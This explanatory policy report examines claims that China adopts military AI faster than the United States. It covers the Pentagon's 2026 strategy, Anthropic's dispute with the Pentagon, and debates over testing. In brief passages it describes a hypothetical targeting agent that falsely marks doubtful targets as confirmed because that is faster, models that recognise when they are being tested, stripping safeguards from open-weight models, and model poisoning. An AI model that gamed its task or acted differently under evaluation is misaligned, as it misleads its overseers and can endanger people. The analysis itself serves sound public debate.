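# Does China Have an Advantage over the United States in Adopting Military and Government AI?

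## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Many American officials argue that China has an advantage because it can put artificial intelligence (AI) into its armed forces and government faster than the United States can, or under fewer restrictions. They often conclude that the United States should loosen its limits on military AI, including those that AI companies place on the use of their products.

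Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made the case for a Chinese advantage at the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2025. According to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*, he said that China's leaders "can dictate top down" once they make something a national priority, and that they can combine their data faster than Americans can. He also said that the adversary "has no rules on this", though he was talking about cyber operations, not military AI in general. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, points to a legal difference. American companies may refuse defence work or attach conditions to it, while Chinese companies are unlikely to refuse and by law cannot. Rostoum leaves open whether this puts the United States at a disadvantage.

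The argument combines a factual part, the asymmetry claim, with a recommendation. It comes apart into four propositions:

1. China adopts military and government AI faster than the United States. Adoption here means putting a technology into regular use, which is more than inventing it, announcing it or buying a prototype.
2. China's armed forces and agencies work under fewer restrictions on what they may do with AI.
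3. This difference gives China a military advantage.
4. The right American response is to loosen restrictions.

China could be behind the United States in adopting AI and still be adopting it faster. American officials tend to say something close to this. In the 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military to "build on its lead over our adversaries in integrating this technology". Yet in remarks quoted in New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*, he also complained that America had been running a "peacetime science fair" against its adversaries' "wartime arms race". Both statements can be true only if the American lead is shrinking, and checking that requires evidence of how both militaries have changed over time.

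Fewer restrictions also don't guarantee fast adoption, because an army with no legal limits may still lack chips, usable data or officers who trust the software. And an army that adopts AI quickly gains little if the software fails in combat. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says only that whether the United States keeps its military edge "may depend" on how fast it builds and adopts AI.

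The recommendation needs support of its own, even if everything before it is true. Suppose that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, brings a ship-recognition tool into regular use in six months, while the US Navy needs two years for an equivalent. Suppose also that no Chinese supplier could refuse the work, and that the tool lets Chinese missile crews find American ships sooner. China is then faster, less restricted and better off for it. But if the American delay came from a long security approval and from sensor data in formats the tool could not read, deleting a supplier's clause against autonomous weapons would not shorten it. The example is invented, but Hegseth's own list of "blockers" includes similar obstacles, among them data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, testing, contracting and hiring.

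One can accept most of the asymmetry claim and still favor other remedies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what the PLA asks its suppliers for. It takes the Chinese effort seriously and calls for faster American procurement, but it also recommends deception and counter-sensing against Chinese surveillance, controls on chip exports, and talks with Beijing. An article from the Army War College warns that adversaries may field autonomous systems faster, and proposes changes meant to narrow the gap while preserving democratic accountability.

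### The kinds of AI at issue

"Military and government AI" covers software with very different uses. Some of it is mundane, such as office assistants that draft, search and summarise. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform of this kind, the month before the January 2026 strategy, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth wants it to reach three million military and civilian staff. Intelligence analysis applies similar techniques to material about other countries. Probasco and colleagues found one request in which the PLA wanted a system to rapidly translate Ukrainian texts, documents and images.

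A decision-support system goes further by gathering information and proposing options, such as targets, to a human who decides. The American example is Maven, which analyses intelligence and has suggested targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). In autonomous drones, the software runs on the aircraft or in the network that directs it. The PLA has also requested a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Drones that fly in coordination are autonomous weapons only if, once activated, they can select and attack targets without further human action.

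In cyber operations, AI searches for weaknesses in software, either to repair them or to exploit them. The US National Security Agency has tried Anthropic's Mythos model both to test the American military's defences and to probe foreign networks. The last group, civil administration and surveillance, runs from the paperwork of public services to the monitoring of whole populations. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study in which Mishel Kondi of the Center for Advanced Defense Studies used more than 300,000 procurement records to examine digital surveillance in Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong.

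A country can lead in one of these and trail in another because they draw on different resources. An office assistant is about as good as the general-purpose model it runs on. Targeting software also needs sensors and a large collection of images in which people have labeled the ships and vehicles. Drone fleets need factories and jam-resistant radio links. Mass surveillance needs cameras and a state that is free to point them at its citizens. Probasco and colleagues, for example, describe China as leading in facial recognition but trailing the United States in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

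Even the lead in models varies with the task. American experts think China is perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models and probably years behind in making advanced chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month gap "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. The Cipher Brief calls a gap of a few months close to meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That gives Americans less reason to be reassured by having better models or alarmed when China narrows the gap.

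The choice of measure can also be a moral one. In July 2020 a Pentagon AI official, Nand Mulchandani, denied that the United States was behind in AI for state repression and control. According to The Washington Times (2020), he said that Washington did not regard such uses as progress, and claimed that the United States led in the applications that mattered for military power. Two people who agree on the facts may disagree about which country is "ahead" if one counts police cameras and the other counts targeting systems.

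### Where restrictions come from

Restrictions on military AI have four sources, and different people can lift each of them.

Law binds a government until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. For example, Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel telecommunications companies to help it target foreigners abroad, but not Americans. Law can also remove a company's freedom to set limits. Rostoum says Chinese law does this by requiring firms to support state objectives.

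A military's own policy is easier to change. Armed forces decide how much testing a system needs and which officer must approve its use, at least where no statute governs these questions. Hegseth's strategy set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and has authority to waive such requirements.

A vendor restriction is a limit that an AI company sets, by contract or usage policy, on how customers may use its model. In the best-known case, Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk over the refusal in March 2026. The strategy would end such limits through an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits. Hegseth gave the department 180 days to add this clause to all its contracts for AI services.

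Finally, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as helping to plan an attack, and the model may still refuse them when the contract allows them. Rostoum reports that Anthropic wants safeguards of this kind, while the government considers them blunt instruments that interfere with lawful intelligence work. A customer who uses a model through the developer's servers needs the developer to change it, but a customer can retrain an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters anyone can download, without the developer's help. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

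A proposal to "loosen restrictions" could therefore mean amending a statute, waiving a test, rewriting a contract or retraining a model, and each carries different risks. Whether China is less restricted also depends on which restrictions are meant. Chinese suppliers may be unable to impose terms on the PLA, but the PLA could still strictly limit how its own officers use AI.

### How each military obtains its AI

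The Pentagon once built its critical technologies itself or tightly controlled those who did. It now buys its most capable AI from private companies with their own shareholders, foreign customers and usage policies. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, welcomed the change at the Reagan forum, saying that commercial innovation had overtaken military research. But a supplier may decline to sell, or may sell only on conditions. The Pentagon can then turn to a competitor if one has an equally good product.

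The PLA's term for bringing AI and related technologies into its forces is "intelligentization", the stage of modernisation that follows mechanization (advanced machinery) and informatization (networks and data). In its annual report on China's military, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the Pentagon wrote that Beijing expects the next revolution in military affairs to come with "intelligentized" warfare.

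According to Probasco and colleagues, state-owned defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology for this, so the PLA has turned increasingly to civilian suppliers. It does so under a policy called military-civil fusion, which draws civilian companies and universities into military development. A second CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examines the policy's results by sorting the winners of PLA AI contracts into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors". According to Army Recognition's account of the study, state conglomerates still receive most of the money, while nontraditional vendors win many of the smaller contracts for software, subsystems and data services.

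The policy extends to civilian universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to Wall Street Journal reporting excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The work included tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones. Companies outside state ownership also sometimes sell the PLA complete military systems. Defense One (2025) cites the Tengden TB-001 drone as one of the first known cases.

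Companies have a legal duty to support the state, but the PLA still advertises for bids. Its requests are unusually detailed, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as an effort to reach companies that have not worked with it before. The PLA would have less reason to advertise if it could order any firm to deliver, so the legal duty seems to coexist with ordinary efforts to attract suppliers.

### What kinds of evidence exist

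Procurement notices are the most informative public source on the Chinese side. Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests show what officers wanted, often in great detail, and how soon they wanted it. As the researchers acknowledge, they don't show whether a supplier delivered, whether the product worked or whether a unit uses it. The collection also leaves out classified purchases and contains no major weapons systems. Because the documents are sensitive and have since gone offline, the researchers didn't cite individual requests, so outsiders can't easily check their readings. A contract award is stronger evidence than a request because it establishes that a supplier took the job, but it is not evidence that anyone uses the product.

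Commentators easily overlook the difference between seeking to run AI models and using them. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) says the House committees' report found that the PLA is "actively using" the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The procurement records it summarises show that the PLA sought servers able to run them. The PLA may well be using the models, but establishing that requires evidence beyond procurement records.

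Official statements reveal doctrine and intent, but they also serve political purposes. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that Beijing had been catching up in generative AI. Two weeks later, Hegseth's strategy described an American lead. The two statements are compatible, but the first helps to justify spending and the second to reassure, so neither is a neutral measurement. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the Pentagon's repeated emphasis on speed and scale as a determination to bring Silicon Valley's rapid iteration into the armed forces. Each side can therefore cite the other's statements as evidence that the other is hurrying.

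Leaks let outsiders read what officials write for one another. In *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, Feng and Tatlow (2026) quote a confidential document from a Chinese university's data centre for overseas Chinese affairs, which frames that work as a contest of political ideologies. Such a document is good evidence about the office that wrote it but weak evidence about the state as a whole, because what leaks is a matter of chance. Anonymous briefings can serve the source's own interests. An unnamed Pentagon official told The New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, but the official had an obvious interest in making the department look quick.

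Exercises and parades prove that hardware exists. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that a PLA surveillance drone spent four minutes in the airspace of Taiwan-controlled Pratas Island on 17 January 2026. Analysts described this and other recent drone operations as rehearsals for a conflict. An observer on the ground can record the drone's route but cannot tell how much of the flying was autonomous. Parades are even weaker evidence. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that the weapons Beijing displayed in September 2025 included some in service and some still in development, according to The Washington Times (2026).

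War is the hardest test of these systems, and only the American military offers recent examples. The PLA last fought a war in the 1970s, as Legis1 notes, so nobody has seen its AI work against an enemy. Maven suggested targets in Iran, which shows that American commanders used it, but not whether it helped them strike faster or more accurately. Armed forces seldom publish the records of errors and outcomes that an outsider would need to judge that.

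## The view that restrictions give China an advantage

Most people who hold this view think that the United States is ahead in military AI. They worry that it will lose the lead by accepting limits that China does not share. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

1. War rewards the side that makes good decisions faster, and AI speeds decisions up.
2. Armed forces learn to use AI by using it, so the side that starts early pulls further ahead.
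3. Chinese companies cannot refuse to work for the state, while American companies can.
4. China will not match American restraint.
5. In a democracy the elected government, not a company, should decide how the military may lawfully use a technology.
6. The United States should therefore remove company limits on lawful military use and cut back slow internal review.

The first four premises are factual, so evidence can count for or against them. The fifth concerns who has the right to decide, and the sixth is the recommendation.

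### Speed and learning

Admiral Paparo, the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, makes the fullest military case for the first premise. In the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), the transcript of a panel at its December defence forum, he describes "decision superiority" as seeing, understanding, deciding and acting better than the enemy. He wants it partly to save lives. If AI can blind or deceive an enemy's sensors, he can send forces into areas where planners now fear losing them.

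Some tasks leave people almost no time to decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gives the example of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. In *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), the transcript of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 19 May, he describes an interceptor in space that would hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. In that time the system must detect the launch, predict the missile's path and get an interceptor to it. An officer who had to approve each shot would have seconds at best. People would have to make the real decision earlier, when they set the conditions under which the system may fire. At the Reagan forum, Horacio Rozanski, who runs the contractor Booz Allen, made a similar point about cyber operations, saying that people cannot keep up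 with software agents that attack a network on their own.

Both examples are defensive. Paparo would rely more on machines as an operation becomes more defensive, and would keep human control over attacks. One can therefore accept the first premise for missile defence and still doubt that faster decisions about whom to attack are better.

The second premise concerns how quickly an organisation puts software into use, finds its faults and replaces it. In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the military to "weaponize learning speed". Operators try a tool in the field and report back within days, developers update it, and the next unit gets a better version. A military that waits for a finished product may discover the product's faults only in wartime. In *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth complained that the department had been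 so unwilling to fail that it never learned.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2026) applies this reasoning to China. It describes a Chinese system that brings civilian AI into the armed forces through state-directed projects, competitions and procurement, then spreads it through contracts. Washington has no comparable central control. The institute thinks the United States could plausibly get ahead anyway by learning faster and replacing failures sooner, though it also sees ways the plan could fail in practice.

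An early start is more likely to produce a growing lead if latecomers cannot easily copy the lessons. If the PLA can watch American forces make expensive mistakes and then adopt what worked, starting first may bring little lasting benefit. Hegseth concedes that rivals can copy American inventions and distil American models (train their own models on the outputs), but believes they cannot copy a culture of open research. Researchers could test the value of an early start by checking whether units that received AI tools early stay ahead of units that received them later.

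### Unequal restraint

Michael stated the third premise in May 2026, when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Chinese Communist Party "can direct their AI industry to build whatever they want". The Pentagon has to persuade American companies to help it develop models for the physics, aerodynamics and materials science that go into weapons. Michael added that Chinese developers distil American models and remove the safeguards, and that China is willing to use AI for intelligence in ways the United States has not considered.

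On the fourth premise, Paparo warned at the Reagan Foundation forum of an "asymmetry" in which potential adversaries have "no guardrails" and use the full power of their AI tools, while Americans hold back for fear of future harm. Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the May hearing, said that China and Russia have fewer governance issues with autonomous systems. These speakers may know more than they can say, since senators had recently received a classified briefing on the AI race with China, but their public remarks contain little that an outsider can check.

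A Chinese company that turned down military work without punishment would be evidence against the third premise. The fourth premise is partly a prediction, and the PLA's rules, exercises and conduct in negotiations are all relevant to it.

Michael applies the fourth premise to the dispute with Anthropic. He told CBS News that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing and would therefore never agree in writing to limits on its ability to defend itself. By this reasoning, the Pentagon should refuse a written ban even on uses it does not plan, because the ban would bind only the United States.

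These premises support the recommendation only if company limits and internal reviews cause much of the American delay or deny the military something it needs. Advocates usually take this factual claim for granted.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Hegseth turned much of this argument into orders in a six-page memorandum dated 9 January 2026, which he announced three days later at SpaceX's launch site in Texas. The memorandum refers to "adversaries" and never names China. But in testimony to the House that May, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, listed deterring China in the Indo-Pacific among the aims the strategy supports.

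Seven "pace-setting projects" form its core. Several involve AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks |
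| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster simulation, with quicker feedback between simulated and real operations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence moves from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Leading commercial models for three million staff, at all classification levels |
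| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A method for building and deploying agents quickly and securely in office work |

Each project has a single leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Michael. Hegseth wanted users to demonstrate the first results within six months. He also gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to run the same way. Stanley's office ranks all the projects by speed and impact.

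Other orders have the same aim. The newest commercial models should reach military users within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet this deadline becomes a primary criterion in choosing models. An office that refuses a request for data from Stanley's staff has seven days to justify the refusal. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

The memorandum tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war when they deal with testing, security approvals and the other "blockers". In the SpaceX speech, Hegseth went further and said that barriers in these areas now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". An operational risk is something that could make a mission fail, such as a shortage of ammunition. Reviewers can expect blame if they approve a faulty system, but nobody may notice the harm done by holding back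 a good one for nine months. Hegseth wants officials to count the harm from delay too.

Paparo had made the moral case for this a month earlier. He said troops take far more physical risk than a commander would like, and far less legal risk. He wanted the military to accept somewhat more legal risk to reduce physical risk. He also said that something bad would happen as a result, and that leaders must be ready to take responsibility for it.

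Hegseth's approach has a weakness, because testing also reduces operational risk. A targeting tool that fails in combat endangers troops, as does one that arrives late. The memorandum requires measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, as well as a benchmark for "model objectivity", but no count of failures or accidents. Project leaders will therefore find it easier to show that they moved quickly than that they moved safely.

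Congress has written some checks into statute, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot remove them. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant's paper for managers of military programs, describes both the demand for wartime speed and the binding requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026.

The any-lawful-use clause applies the same thinking to suppliers. In his speech, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. That definition makes no allowance for a supplier's ethical objection to a lawful use. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expects tension with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI, and suggests that companies may have to consider separate products for the military.

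### What "imperfect alignment" means

In the memorandum's most disputed sentence, Hegseth tells the military that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research means the match between what a system does and what its developers or users intend. An agent assigned to clear a backlog of possible targets would be misaligned if it learned to mark doubtful cases as confirmed because this is faster. An image-recognition program that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher is inaccurate rather than misaligned, but officials may use "alignment" loosely enough to cover both.

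"Alignment" in this sentence could also mean agreement among all the offices concerned, as managers use the word. In the SpaceX speech, the sentence directly follows a complaint about committees that take months or years, so Hegseth may only be telling officials to stop waiting for consensus. The technical meaning is more likely in a strategy about AI, and The Decoder read the sentence that way when a naval AI strategy repeated it in mid-2026.

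If Hegseth does mean the behavior of AI systems, the sentence gives little guidance, because he applies one general judgement to all of them. No existing model is perfectly aligned, so a commander who insisted on perfection would never use one. How much misalignment to tolerate depends on the system. A drafting assistant that ignores part of an instruction wastes a few minutes, but an agent that helps to carry out attacks could kill the wrong people.

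### How the argument developed

Much of the argument goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and urged the military to be ready for AI by 2025. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they expected that Russia and China would not keep any promise to comply. That expectation is an early version of the fourth premise. But the commissioners wanted humans to keep control of nuclear launches, and they thought rigorous testing was the way to earn commanders' confidence in AI.

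Democrats also saw adopting AI as urgent. When Jake Sullivan (2024), President Biden's national security adviser, announced a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, he called for new capabilities and new doctrine. He presented the memorandum as a strategy for both using AI and managing its risks. Hegseth also saw adoption as urgent, but he came to treat many of the safeguards as obstacles.

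Michael has since become the argument's most active advocate. In December 2025 he said that the United States was ahead. In May 2026 he put the lead at six to twelve months and, citing a Commerce Department evaluation, said it had recently grown by a few months. In August 2026 he warned that China could overtake the United States. These statements are compatible, because a country can lose a lead of any size. But the case for more speed is the same whether the lead grows or shrinks, so it does not depend much on measurements of the lead.

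Michael also cites this rivalry in arguing against company limits. According to an Associated Press story in The Republic, he came to see Anthropic's ethical restrictions as an irrational obstacle to giving drone swarms and underwater vehicles more autonomy, something rivals like China could also do. He told senators that Anthropic's contract also ruled out battle management, weapons development, directing interceptions and targeting an adversary's military infrastructure. Those terms were confidential, and Senator Gary Peters asked to see them.

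In Congress, support for winning the AI race is broader than support for loosening the rules. Ernst argued that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was not written for the current pace, and Michael agreed that it "absolutely needs updating". Both said that an updated directive should still fit American values. Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, also called AI a race that the United States must win, but did not accept Chinese conduct as a reason to drop American rules. She pointed out that the Soviet Union had also been willing to do things that Americans were not. She has introduced a bill to keep a human in life-and-death decisions and nuclear launches, and to bar domestic surveillance.

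The defence industry's supporters often object to restrictions other than vendors' limits on autonomous weapons. At the Reagan forum, Rozanski called China "more reckless than we are" and said the United States could not win by slowing itself down, but the rules he objected to were a patchwork of state laws. Joe Lonsdale, whose firm 8VC invests in defence companies, complained of more than a thousand proposed state AI laws. Stephen Ehikian, chief executive of the software company C3 AI, said his staff spent most of their time connecting and cleaning data. All three stand to profit from faster military buying. Their complaints may be justified, but they do little to support removing a vendor's limits on autonomous weapons. Lonsdale even expected China to have more difficulty adopting AI, because local officials own many of the businesses it would disrupt.

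### Who should decide

The fifth premise does not depend on China. Michael put it most directly in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), where he refused to let any company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Voters can remove a president or a senator over the use of force, but not the head of an AI company. An aircraft manufacturer has no veto over the missions its bombers fly, and on this view a software company should not have one either.

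According to Pirate Wires, Anthropic wanted to judge cases outside its terms one by one, and Michael answered that he could not know "every exception for a three-million-person department" in advance. On this view, a general rule allowing any lawful use would mean that neither side had to foresee every emergency.

One reply is that a company that sets conditions on its sales isn't making national policy, because the government can buy from another company. That argument is weaker when few companies make frontier models. Michael told senators that when he took responsibility for AI, the department had a partnership with only one such company, though it has since signed up seven.

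Michael also worries about dependence, since a supplier might shut off a system because it disliked how the military was using it. Fortune (2026) reports that he has also raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it fails the military. This concern doesn't depend on China either, and the any-lawful-use clause addresses only part of it. The clause removes a supplier's contractual grounds for cutting off a lawful use, but it cannot stop a rogue employee from tampering with the model. To guard against that, the Pentagon needs security checks, copies under its own control and more than one supplier.

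The democratic argument also supports only part of the recommendation. Slotkin agrees that companies should not set the rules, and concludes that Congress should. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two limits into law, Michael's principle would require the Pentagon to obey them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the law has not yet "caught up" with some of the dangers.

According to CBS News, the Pentagon responds that federal law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans and that internal military policies already restrict fully autonomous weapons. The policies are a weaker safeguard than the law because the department can change them without a vote in Congress, and Michael wants to update the one on autonomous weapons.

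The principle also gives no reason to cut back internal review, because the officials who test software and approve it for military networks already work for the elected government. The case for overruling them depends on the premises about speed, learning and Chinese conduct. If China proved slower or more cautious than Paparo and Ernst believe, that case would be much less urgent, but Michael's objection to company vetoes would be just as strong.

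## The view that restrictions cost little and can strengthen a military

Many defence scholars and former officers want the United States to adopt AI faster but doubt that loosening limits would help much. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, reject a "false dichotomy" between faster adoption and responsible use. Both are former Pentagon officials, and Plumb was its chief digital and AI officer. They blame delays on slow administration and budgeting. As a counterexample, they cite a command-and-control programme in which engineers worked directly with users. It produced a first working version in 18 months and spread worldwide six months later. Plumb's old office led that programme, so the example isn't neutral.

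In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Paul Scharre similarly calls it a "fallacy" that ethics policies are holding adoption back. He points instead to slow procurement and military cultures that resist change. Hegseth also complains about bureaucracy, but he considers much of the Pentagon's testing and review part of the problem, while Scharre wants both more speed and better testing.

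People who hold this view defend two kinds of limits: the government's own testing and limits set by companies. One can support either without the other. The argument about trust applies to testing. The argument about reliability also supports testing, and Anthropic extends it to a company's right to refuse a use. The arguments about cooperation and democratic values mostly support company limits.

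### Trust and testing

The Pentagon can order units to install a program, but it cannot easily make officers rely on it in combat. An officer who doubts the program may ignore it, or check every answer by hand and lose the time it was supposed to save. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that "trust in AI systems will ultimately dictate the scale of their use." A defence official told him that during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler attributes this to missing doctrine and training, so more testing alone might not have changed the captain's mind.

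In a more serious case, Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three aircrew. CNAS reports that after the second incident the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. A military that fields a system early can lose all the time it gained if one bad failure leads commanders to switch the system off.

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) separate two checks that people who complain about delay often lump together. Security accreditation checks whether software would endanger the network it runs on. It can take 12 to 18 months, and by then the developer has often replaced the model under review, so Kane and Chaudhry would speed it up with provisional approvals and continuous monitoring. Capability evaluation tests whether the system does what its vendor claims, and when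 it fails. They would keep this evaluation even if accreditation became faster, because "a commander only fields what has passed a test they trust".

The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for such tests. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half, according to Kane and Chaudhry, or by nearly 74 percent, according to Steckler. Steckler wants to modernise testing rather than abolish it, and recommends teams that attack AI systems as an enemy would, practice ranges where units can crash drones, and anonymous channels for reporting equipment that doesn't work.

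Morgan Plummer (2025), a former Army officer and defence official, replies in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that trust is "earned in exercises, deployments, and dirty real-world fighting conditions". Plummer recalls radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. Ukraine has gone furthest in judging systems by their use in the field. It cut testing and approval for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier there told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

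That works when the product is a cheap drone with a human pilot. Steckler doubts that it would work for complex autonomous systems, whose failures are more serious. Plummer also supports checks, and wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust in an AI system before it goes into production. He disagrees largely about who should do the testing and where. A unit also tests a tool when it tries the tool in an exercise and reports the faults.

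Tests can also create undeserved trust in a system. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) predicts that trust will replace capability as the main constraint on military AI, but explains why it may be hard to establish. In one experiment, researchers trained a software agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. The agent looked successful, but it had only learned to go right, and it kept doing so when the researchers moved the coin. More capable models may also recognise when they are being tested. On some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The case for testing therefore depends on whether evaluators can build tests that resemble war and that models cannot easily recognise as tests.

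### Weapons that endanger their own side

An unreliable weapon can kill friendly troops, as the Patriot did, or leave them exposed. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that AI systems may miss real threats as well as mistake civilians for targets. Steckler gives two older examples of weapons rushed into service. In Vietnam, marines had to rely on the M-16 rifle, which was prone to failure. In the Second World War, the United States lost more B-29 bombers to engine trouble than to enemy fire. But the B-29 let the United States bomb Japan from great distances, so a military may reasonably accept an unreliable weapon if it has no other that can do the job.

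Anthropic's first reason for refusing to let its models power fully autonomous weapons is reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Amodei, its chief executive, calls partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and says fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. But he says today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He also says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept.

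Amodei's other reason is oversight, a concern that better engineering would not remove. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he described a large army of drones or robots with no human soldiers to decide "who to target, who to shoot at". Human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order. An army of machines that obeyed every order would remove that check and give more power to the few people in command.

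Some officers share the concern about reliability. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven and then the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that no current large language model belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon and that it is "ludicrous even to suggest it". Marcus reprinted his comments in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets one day, but he said people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", Sentinel Colorado reported.

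Neither officer's point requires letting a company veto military uses of its model. The Pentagon already has a directive on autonomous weapons, which Shanahan described at the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. The directive permits weapons that select their own targets, but requires senior officials to review them before design and again before fielding. Anthropic knows its model's weaknesses better than the Pentagon does, and its refusal resembles an aircraft maker's warning about how much weight a wing can bear. But the Pentagon can test the model inside a particular weapon, for a particular mission. If the model passed those tests, concerns about its reliability would no longer support a refusal.

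Shanahan also said he had sometimes felt that people were setting a higher standard for machines than for humans. He wants data comparing people, machines, and people working with machines. If a machine made fewer fatal mistakes than the soldiers it replaced, banning it as unreliable would lead to more deaths.

### Engineers and allies

Advocates of limits also argue that a military that respects them will find more people willing to help it. A few companies build frontier models, and their engineers can easily find other work. Engineers who think the military will use their models for things they consider wrong may protest or leave, and their employers may then avoid defence work to keep them.

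This happened at Google in 2018. O'Brien (2026) recounts in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* that so many employees protested against Project Maven that the company declined to renew its contract and pledged not to use AI in weaponry. Shanahan was on the other side of that dispute. In February 2026 he wrote that he was sympathetic to Anthropic's position, "More so than I was to Google's in 2018". That month workers at OpenAI and Google also published an open letter supporting Amodei's stand, although both companies were competing with Anthropic for military business.

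The Pentagon lost a supplier because of the Google protest, but Maven continued, and by 2026 Google was again selling AI to the military. An open letter doesn't show how many of its signatories would resign. The claim that looser limits drive away talent is still mostly an assertion, because its advocates offer no count of departures or of projects that suffered. Researchers could test it by comparing resignations and job applications at AI companies before and after they accept an any-lawful-use clause. They would also have to count engineers who prefer an employer with fewer conditions on defence work.

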